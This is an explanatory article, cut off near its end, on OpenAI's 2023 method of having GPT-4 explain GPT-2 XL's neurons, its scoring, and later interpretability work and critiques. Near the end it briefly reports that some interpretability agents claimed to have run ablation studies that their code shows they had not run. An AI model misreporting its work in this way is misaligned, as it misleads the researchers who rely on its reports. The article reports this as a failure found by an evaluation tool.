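# "Language models can explain neurons in language models": OpenAI's case for automated interpretability

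## How GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons and scored the explanations

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the internal workings of other AI models. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its answers, and for language models, people long did most of this work themselves. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a paper by ten OpenAI researchers, presented a way to automate it. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They then tested each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. Most of the explanations did poorly on this test. The researchers argued that the method would improve as AI models improved, and others soon adopted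 the test in their own work.

OpenAI's shorter post, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, explains why the company did this work. A model's outputs may not show whether it relies on a biased rule of thumb or is being deceptive, but examining its internals might. OpenAI also wanted to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, so that this research could speed up along with AI development.

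### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of blocks. Each block in a GPT model has two parts, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward (or MLP) layer then computes new numbers from the result.

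A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward layer. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines it as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. That number is the neuron's activation. Each neuron has a separate activation for each token, so a 64-token passage yields 64 activations per neuron. If a neuron's activation is near zero on most text but high on the names of months, one might guess that the neuron detects months.

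Researchers have traditionally guessed what a neuron responds to by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. At five minutes a neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL is also small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI was concerned with networks that have tens or hundreds of billions.

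### Earlier methods for image networks

Researchers had already automated the labelling of neurons in networks that process images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched each unit of a network to a fixed list of concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels that mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. The concepts cover objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the researchers ran every image through the network and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. The image regions above the threshold form a mask, *M*. Broden supplies another mask, *L*, for the pixels that show the concept. The score for the pair is the overlap of the two masks divided by the area that they cover together, summed over the images:

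$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

If a unit's active regions and the lamps in the images together cover 1,000 pixels, and 100 of those pixels fall in both masks, the score is 0.1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept when the score passed 0.04, and kept the highest-scoring concept if several qualified. They found that the ranking of networks stayed stable at other thresholds. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

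That shortfall points to the method's main limit. A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden scores badly, even if a person would recognise the concept at once.

Bau and colleagues also found some evidence that single units were worth labelling. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%.

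*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) did away with the fixed list. Its method, MILAN, takes the image regions on which a neuron is most active and searches for a free-text description that has high pointwise mutual information with them. *MAMI* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, writes this out for a description *d* and a set of regions *E*:

$$\text{MILAN} = \arg\max_d \; \big[\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)\big]$$

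The first term raises the score of descriptions that are probable given the regions, and the second lowers the score of descriptions that are probable whatever the regions show, such as generic phrases. Suppose "an object" has probability 0.10 given the regions and 0.08 in general, while "a bicycle wheel" has probability 0.02 given the regions and 0.0005 in general. The difference of the logarithms is about 0.2 for "an object" and 3.7 for "a bicycle wheel", so MILAN picks "a bicycle wheel" even though "an object" is more probable given the regions.

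According to *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such methods, MILAN's developers collected a dataset of descriptions that people had written for image regions. They trained an image-captioning model on the dataset to estimate the first probability, and a small language model on the same descriptions to estimate the second. An adjustable weight sets how much the second term counts. Because MILAN depends on this dataset, it is hard to apply to tasks that the dataset does not cover.

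Bills and colleagues applied the idea to text instead of images, without purpose-built labels. GPT-4 could write the descriptions without special training. The larger change was in the scoring. Bau and colleagues could check the label "lamp" only because someone had outlined the lamps in their images. One of GPT-2 XL's neurons appeared to respond to similes, but nobody had marked every simile in millions of tokens of ordinary text. GPT-4 could do this kind of marking for any explanation that could be put into words.

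### From activations to an explanation

The method explains the neurons of a subject model, here GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that explanation. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with the simulation and scoring.

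According to Lee and colleagues, the process starts with 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the subject model's training data. Atkinson and Feucht's university class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give the number as 50,000. The subject model processes every excerpt while software records each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, the software then ranks the excerpts by their highest single activation and sends a few from the top (five, according to Lee and colleagues) to the explainer.

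Bills and colleagues used the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly because they found that these led to better explanations than random excerpts. However, a neuron's weaker activations on other text may follow a different pattern, which GPT-4 could not detect from the top excerpts alone.

The explainer, GPT-4, receives the neuron's activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. The prompt lists the excerpt one token per line, with a tab and the rescaled activation after each token. The instructions are to summarise in a single sentence what activates the neuron, without listing example words. A few worked examples come first, each with another neuron's activations and a good explanation of that neuron. The prompt ends with the words "this neuron activates for", and GPT-4 completes the sentence.

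Lee and colleagues calculated that this format takes four times as many tokens as the excerpts alone, and they measured an average prompt length of 2,338 tokens. The average fell to 959 when they instead showed the explainer plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens.

### From an explanation to simulated activations

An explanation such as "names of fruit" may sound right and still be wrong, so the next step tests it on excerpts the explainer was not given. The simulator receives the explanation and the tokens of a new excerpt, but not the neuron's true activations. It then predicts the activation for each token as a number from 0 to 10, the same scale used in the explainer's prompt. Like that prompt, the simulator's prompt opens with a few worked examples for other neurons.

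OpenAI's code calculates the simulated activations from GPT-4's output probabilities instead of having GPT-4 write the numbers. The prompt lists the whole excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. At each of those places, the code reads the probability GPT-4 assigned to each possible number and averages the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gives a 60% probability to 10 and a 40% probability to 0 on some token, the simulated activation is 6. One pass through the model covers all 64 tokens, while a slower version of the simulator needs a separate request for each. The averaging also retains the simulator's uncertainty, since an uncertain token gets a middling number.

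The method requires the simulator's token probabilities, which made exact replication difficult for outsiders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure a few months later in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but OpenAI's public interface returned token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and not for GPT-4. They therefore used GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Lee and colleagues had the same problem and also used a version of GPT-3.5, so the scores in both papers come from a different simulator than the one OpenAI used.

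### The explanation score

The last step compares the simulated activations with the true ones. The explanation score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two. With *a* for the true activations, *s* for the simulated ones, and a bar for the mean of each:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

The sums run over the tokens in all the scoring excerpts together. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones. A score of 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative score means the simulator tended to predict high activations where the true ones were low.

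A small invented example shows how the score behaves. The explainer has proposed "names of fruit", and the test text has only five tokens.

| Token | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 |
| bought | 0 | 0 |
| apples | 8 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 6 | 0 |

The true activations have a mean of 2.8 and the simulated ones a mean of 2. Subtracting each mean from its activations, multiplying the paired deviations and adding the products gives 52 for the top of the fraction. The squared deviations add up to 60.8 for the true activations and 80 for the simulated ones, so the bottom is the square root of 60.8 × 80, or about 69.7. The score is 52 / 69.7, about 0.75.

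The score was 0.75 because the explanation missed "bread". The simulator predicted 10 for "apples", where the true activation was 8, but this didn't lower the score. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so a 5 would also have given 0.75. If the simulator had predicted 7 for "bread", the score would have been above 0.99. An explanation can therefore miss one of a neuron's two active tokens and still get a score that looks good. The score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the explainer made. The neuron might respond to food in general, in which case "names of fruit" is too narrow, or it might respond to fruit and to an unrelated category that includes bread.

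The score also depends heavily on which excerpts are used. Random-only scoring uses randomly drawn text, which better represents the neuron's normal behavior, but most neurons are strongly active only rarely. If a neuron activates strongly on one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each have only about a 6% chance of including a strong activation. Without one, the score would depend entirely on how well the simulator predicted weak background activity.

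Top-and-random scoring avoids this by mixing random excerpts with excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, used five of each. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the mix: many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short explanation of everything a neuron does. It is still useful to know whether the explainer can describe the neuron's strongest behaviour.

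Top-and-random scores are higher than random-only scores, but part of the gain is artificial. Half of the excerpts contain large activations and half mostly contain small ones, so a simulator can score well just by telling the two groups apart. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of text was used. Cunningham and colleagues thought random text preferable in principle, given a large enough sample, but used the mixture because their sample was small. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) later ran sanity checks on 18 metrics and found that correlation was a sound measure but that top-and-random sampling was biased.

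### Two checks on the score

Correlation measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations. It does not measure whether the errors matter to the subject model, which uses those activations to predict the next token. Bills and colleagues devised a causal test for this, ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones, let the subject model carry on from there, and compare its next-token predictions with those of the untouched model. For comparison, they replace the activations with the neuron's mean activation, which is what one would guess with no explanation at all. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

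$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here *m(x)* stands for the subject model's predictions on a text *x*, *n* for the neuron's activations, *s(x)* for the simulated values and *μ* for the mean. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The formula averages it over the tokens of each text and then over texts. If the simulated values shift the predictions by 0.002 and the mean shifts them by 0.010, the ablation score is 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, a simulation no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

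Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the gold standard of the two methods, but it takes a lot of computation. The subject model has to run again with the altered neuron, and someone first has to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 scale into the neuron's own units. Correlation scoring requires neither step. Bills and colleagues found it a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and used it for most of their results, so most of the published scores measure how well the simulator predicts a neuron's activations, not how replacing those activations affects the subject model.

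Bills and colleagues also had human contractors evaluate explanations, and the contractors preferred those with higher scores. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and read them as the simulator, so an explanation could in theory score well because its wording carried information that GPT-4 could use but a human reader could not. The contractors' preference makes this less of a worry. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because a plausible mistake can mislead people as well as models.

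### The released dataset

OpenAI published the explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with its code and a website, Neuron Viewer, that shows each neuron's explanation next to the text that activates it. The data include each neuron's activations on random excerpts and on the excerpts that activate it most, as well as the neurons in other layers it is most strongly connected to. Other researchers could therefore test new explanations on the same neurons without repeating the whole computation. Within months, Lee and colleagues used the published scores to pick out neurons that GPT-4 had explained fairly well, and compared their own explanations with OpenAI's.

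Repeating the procedure on another model was expensive, and OpenAI itself called it "quite compute intensive". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later built a cheaper pipeline, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2, which are neuron-like units that a second network extracts from GPT-2. Its own pipeline, with the openly available model Llama 3.1 writing the explanations, would cost $1,300 for the same number of features.

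## Low scores and the argument that explanations improve with AI capability

GPT-4 explained few of GPT-2 XL's neurons well. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) puts the average explanation score of the 2023 work at 0.151. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so a score of 0.15 means that the simulated activations captured about 2% of the variance in the true ones. GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. This standard requires a score of about 0.7 and is lenient, because it allows up to half of a neuron's behaviour to remain unexplained.

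More than 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said these explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but they may not describe what the neuron does on other text. OpenAI also said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones well.

Scores fell in later layers. Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table to find out how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on single tokens, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. The table predicts the neuron's average activation for each token wherever that token appears, so its prediction for "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan". In a variant, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. If the table predicts a neuron as well as GPT-4's explanation does, the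 neuron may do little more than detect certain tokens. Dan Mossing, one of the OpenAI researchers, used such comparisons to find less trivial neurons, including the one that appeared to respond to similes.

The researchers also paid contractors to write explanations. These scored higher than GPT-4's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a paper that reuses OpenAI's data, describes both sets of scores as low. GPT-4's explanations also tended to be too broad, naming a general category where a narrower one would have fitted the text better. The low human scores suggest a limit to how much better explainers could help, because some of the shortfall probably comes from the simulator, the demand for a short explanation, or neurons that have no short explanation.

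### Why OpenAI expected the scores to rise

OpenAI presented the low scores as a starting point. It argued that people cannot inspect every neuron in a large network by hand, but that GPT-4 can do the work instead, and researchers can use the automatic scores to improve the method. In its experiments, scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. OpenAI concluded that interpretability could keep up with advances in AI, because each new generation of models would explain neurons better.

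The work was part of OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, the "third pillar" of its approach to alignment. OpenAI eventually wanted models to form, test and revise any kind of hypothesis about a network, as a human researcher does, and to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after deployment. It acknowledged that the techniques were still far from detecting something like dishonesty.

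The same progress that produces better explainers also produces larger models to explain, so the conclusion holds only if explainers improve faster than their subjects get harder to explain. OpenAI's post doesn't state this assumption. The argument also assumes that a higher score indicates a better explanation, which *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested a few months later.

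### What happened when OpenAI changed the models

Bills and colleagues separately varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger explainers raised the scores slowly. Larger subject models made the scores fall sharply, which OpenAI suggested might be because later layers are harder to explain. If these trends held, a new generation of larger models could easily be worse at explaining itself than the previous generation was.

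Simulators also improved with size, although they still did worse than people in human evaluation. A correct explanation gets a low score when the simulator is weak. If the explanation is "the second half of a simile" and the simulator fails to recognise similes, the low score counts against the explainer. Some of the improvement OpenAI expected could therefore come from better simulation of the same explanations.

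Two other changes helped. One was having GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its explanation, the researchers ran these through the subject model, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation in light of the activations. For example, if GPT-4's explanation was "names of fruit", it might write sentences about bread and cheese. If the neuron is active on those too, "names of food" would be a better explanation. The excerpts that activate a neuron most may not include the case that would correct a mistake, so it helps that GPT-4 can write one.

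The researchers also trained models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's summed input into its output, and some of these models were easier to explain. This approach changes the model being explained instead of improving the explainer, so it doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

### Does the explainer have to be the stronger model?

Readers of the paper soon disagreed about how capable an explainer has to be. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that interpreting a model takes a larger model, because a smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms and analysing it should take proportionally more intelligence. The commenter had noticed something similar when arguing with people less used to debate, who understood each claim but missed how the claims fitted together.

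Another participant thought that an explainer only had to pass some threshold of ability, and saw no reason for that threshold to rise with the size of the model being explained. A larger model has more neurons, but each could be as simple as those in a smaller one. Suppose every neuron performs one simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. Someone starting from nothing will find a neuron in layer 32 far more complicated than one in layer 6, but anyone who already understands layer 31 has only one more simple step to learn.

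OpenAI's method did not allow this shortcut, because GPT-4 explained neurons in every layer directly in terms of the input text, without explanations of the neurons that feed into them. Scores could therefore fall in later layers and larger models even if each neuron were simple to describe in terms of the layer below. The 2023 trends are thus clearer evidence against the method than against the threshold view.

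Someone else in the discussion predicted that GPT-6 could probably explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. A sceptic replied that such explanations may not exist, however capable the explainer, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

### Transluce's descriptions of Llama's neurons

Work published in October 2024 by Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability start-up, bears on both the scaling argument and the dispute. They described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. Because these neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, the researchers described each direction separately.

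They kept OpenAI's basic scheme and changed most of its parts. They collected the excerpts on which each neuron was most active from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text. They gave the explainer ordinary text with the most active tokens in double braces, instead of listing a number after every token, and this produced higher-scoring descriptions. They also asked for many descriptions of each neuron, varying the excerpts and the worked example in the prompt each time, and kept the highest-scoring one.

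One neuron shows why this helped. Five descriptions of it scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The low-scoring ones mentioned technical terms, capital letters and reliability. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a pattern that is easy to miss among excerpts about different subjects in several languages.

Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly from a description and a text. They then trained GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons so that it could produce good descriptions in fewer attempts. The published descriptions are the best of 25 attempts by this model. The whole database cost about $21,000 in model fees and computing time, or $0.046 per neuron.

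For comparison, a human expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert, a co-author of the paper, had consistently outscored three other people in a trial. The expert saw the same excerpts as the explainer and could check a description's score and revise it. Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions with their trained simulator and with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted as OpenAI had but did not train for the task.

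| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human expert | Neurons where the automated description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted 70B model | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The comparison with the 70B model is fairer, because the 8B simulator had been trained on descriptions much like those it was scoring. The automated method still scored higher than the expert with the 70B model, although it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert wrote about three and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations had scored lower than those written by people.

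It is harder to say whether the results support the claim that better models give better explanations. The gains that Choi and colleagues measured came largely from sampling repeatedly, selecting descriptions and training on them. With repeated sampling, the average score of the best description followed a power law in the number of attempts and levelled off towards a ceiling. Training raised the ceiling, and the best of 50 attempts by the trained GPT-4o-mini scored about as well as the best of 150 by the untrained one. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, perhaps because its descriptions became less varied.

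Finally, the researchers trained an explainer from the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database. It scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. This favours the threshold view, because an explainer the same size as its subject did at least as well as the model whose descriptions it was trained on. However, the result doesn't show that the Llama explainer could have learned to write good descriptions without those examples.

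In Llama, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas OpenAI's scores declined in later layers. The most common scores were close to 0 in most layers of OpenAI's subject model and close to 0.5 or higher in Llama. However, Choi and colleagues changed the subject model, the text, the simulator and the mix of excerpts, and 20 of their 25 scoring excerpts were ones that activated the neuron most. Even when they went back to OpenAI's prompt format, their average was higher than 0.151. The rise in scores since 2023 therefore does not measure how much explainers improved.

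A cleaner test would replace only GPT-4 as explainer and keep GPT-2 XL's neurons, the excerpts and the simulator fixed. The *oai_token-act-pair* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing explanations, lists recent explanations that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote using OpenAI's prompts. Some of these describe units of Gemma 2B rather than GPT-2 XL, so their scores would not be comparable with those from 2023.

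### Explainers that run experiments

The first comment in the LessWrong discussion proposed a larger role for the explainer. People would work out how to analyse a few parts of a network, and GPT-4 would then repeat the procedure on the rest, using data-analysis tools and access to GPT-2's weights. The commenter added that this could fail because each part might need a different kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure for GPT-4 to repeat.

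*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that chooses its own experiments to investigate neurons in networks that process images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write short Python programs that operate a set of tools. One tool retrieves the 15 images in a standard collection that activate the neuron most. Others generate images from a description, edit existing images and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs in bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate an image of a child in a bow tie, or replace the dog's bow tie with a plain shirt, and see whether the activation changes. It repeats such experiments until it settles on a description of the neuron.

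MAIA can also prompt a new instance of GPT-4V to describe the images without access to the earlier experiments. The researchers included this tool to limit confirmation bias.

The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image networks. They compared it with MILAN, which describes a fixed set of image regions in a single step, and, on a quarter of the neurons, with human experts who had the same tools as MAIA. For each neuron, GPT-4 turned each of the three descriptions into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, 42 in all. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's activations.

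Pooling the prompts makes the test stricter, as Rott Shaham and colleagues explain. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one method describes it only as "trains". The test can then include dog images, generated from another method's prompts, that should leave the neuron inactive if that description is complete. The neuron's high activations on these images count against the description. MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks and often matched the experts.

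The researchers also made 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the correct one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. MAIA's small lead over the experts is best read as a tie, because the judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's more often, 83% of the time.

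Another experiment tested whether MAIA's findings had uses beyond describing neurons. The researchers took a network that classified four breeds of dog and had learned to rely on the background, because each breed usually appeared in front of the same kind of scenery. From 50 informative neurons, MAIA selected 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time on test images with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method that selected equally few neurons from the same data reached 75.7%. It reached 86.5% with training images that paired breeds and backgrounds evenly, which MAIA did not have.

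MAIA did worse when the researchers removed either the real images or the ability to generate new ones, and better when they gave it a stronger image generator. They concluded that its tools might be limiting it more than its skill. It still needed human supervision, because it sometimes favoured evidence for its first guess or drew conclusions from too few images. These results support OpenAI's hope that models could test hypotheses as researchers do. But GPT-4V was explaining much simpler image networks, so the results don't show whether a model can explain another model as capable as itself.

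Later researchers adapted the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gave a similar agent more freedom in writing code and let it run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) used a compact version of MAIA, with models that can run locally, to label visual concepts in up to 25 rounds of experiments. *NeuronScope* (2026) explained neurons in language models that respond to several things. One agent split a long explanation into single conditions that an experiment could refute, and another grouped the conditions by meaning, so that each neuron got several short explanations instead of one vague one.

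By late 2026, models could also work directly on a network's weights, without using activations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described research by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified the weights of a model, which it received as a list of numbers in text. Willison reproduced one of the examples on a laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller open model. In 2023, GPT-4 had only excerpts and activations to work from. Reading weights directly is an advance over that, although a network that fits into a prompt is far smaller than a current language model.

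As agents do more of the work, people have more trouble checking it. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker presented MechEvalAgent, a system for evaluating automated interpretability research. It checks whether the work followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether the findings extend to new cases. The speaker reported, among other failures, that some agents claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they had not. The speaker argued that automation will not advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents.

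## Whether a high score shows that an explanation is true

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations were accurate. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and checked whether each explanation matched the text that activated the neuron. In a separate experiment, they changed the activations of groups of neurons to see whether GPT-2 XL used those neurons as the explanations suggested.

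### Precision and recall

An explanation can be too broad, too narrow or both. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and it falls when the explanation is too broad. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation, and it falls when the explanation is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "pet" has a precision and recall of 1. "Dog" also has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.67 because it misses the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.5 because it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

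To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and left out the rest. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the explanation.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the texts that the explanations predicted would activate them, and the explanations missed half of the texts that did. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. The F1 score fell to zero when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain real information. But they were often wrong about simple cases. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week"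 was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation among these neurons. The correlation might be stronger across all neurons, because these 300 scores all lay between 0.8 and 1. The test counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while OpenAI's score gives most weight to strong activations. The test's low threshold makes high recall harder but high precision easier, so it cannot explain the low precision.

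### How a wrong explanation can score well

Huang and colleagues explained the mismatch with an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". Top-and-random scoring uses five texts that activate the neuron most, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. The simulator predicts high activations on "2000" and is right. Its mistake shows up only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the texts. If a fraction *p* of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

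$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When *p* is 0.1%, the five random texts expose the error about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the explanation gets a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false. It would take almost 700 random texts to have an even chance of catching the error. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing test sentences based on the explanation, so that about half of them would contain "2001".

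OpenAI researchers later reported a real case of this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which shares six authors with the 2023 paper. One unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored high. They concluded that the 2023 score depends too much on recall, and that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would be extremely expensive.

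### Swapping activations between texts

A neuron may activate on years even if the model doesn't use it to process them. Huang and colleagues tested for this with interchange interventions. They recorded a neuron's activation on one text, then substituted it for the neuron's activation on a different text.

Suppose the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't encode the year in a way that matters for this task. Ablation scoring also changes activations, but it only measures how much the model's predictions change, not whether they change as the explanation implies.

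The researchers chose tasks about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which appear in about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The model had to convert miles to kilometres, compare years, change the tense of a verb or name a country's capital. For each task, the researchers swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose explanations matched the concept and had the highest scores. They compared these neurons with random ones, and with neurons they had picked directly for being active on the relevant words and mostly inactive on others.

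On most tasks, editing neurons picked by their explanations had about as much effect as editing random ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons picked directly.

In the first layer, the top 20% of directly picked neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, so neurons that mattered did exist and the explanations had failed to identify them. However, that 20% is more than a thousand neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. An explanation that fails this test may still correctly describe when a neuron is active. It may also hold for some task that nobody tried, although Huang and colleagues argue that each failed task makes this less likely.

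### Vague explanations

Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is suitable for explaining neurons. One of OpenAI's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean toppings, Italian food or both. Readers of the dataset cannot ask GPT-4 what it meant, as they could ask a person in conversation. Huang and colleagues suggested using a language with exact rules, such as a programming language.

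In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise, a language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. It has three basic parts. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A lexeme matches all forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches anything in a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". These parts can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, made optional, or limited to a certain context. For the unit active on "don't stop" and "can't stop", one could write `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]`, which excludes other uses of "stop".

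Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use this language and ordinary English to describe the neuron-like features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from a model. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one English method and 55 for a version of OpenAI's. In one case, `[:symbol 54:]` replaced a long sentence about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". Symbols remove the ambiguity that Huang and colleagues complained about, but fields only reduce it, because a model or a person still has to decide what counts as a colour or a food.

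### Detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI looked for scores that took less compute than simulation and gave more weight to precision. Because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, they thought an explanation should mainly help a reader tell when the feature is active, rather than how active it is.

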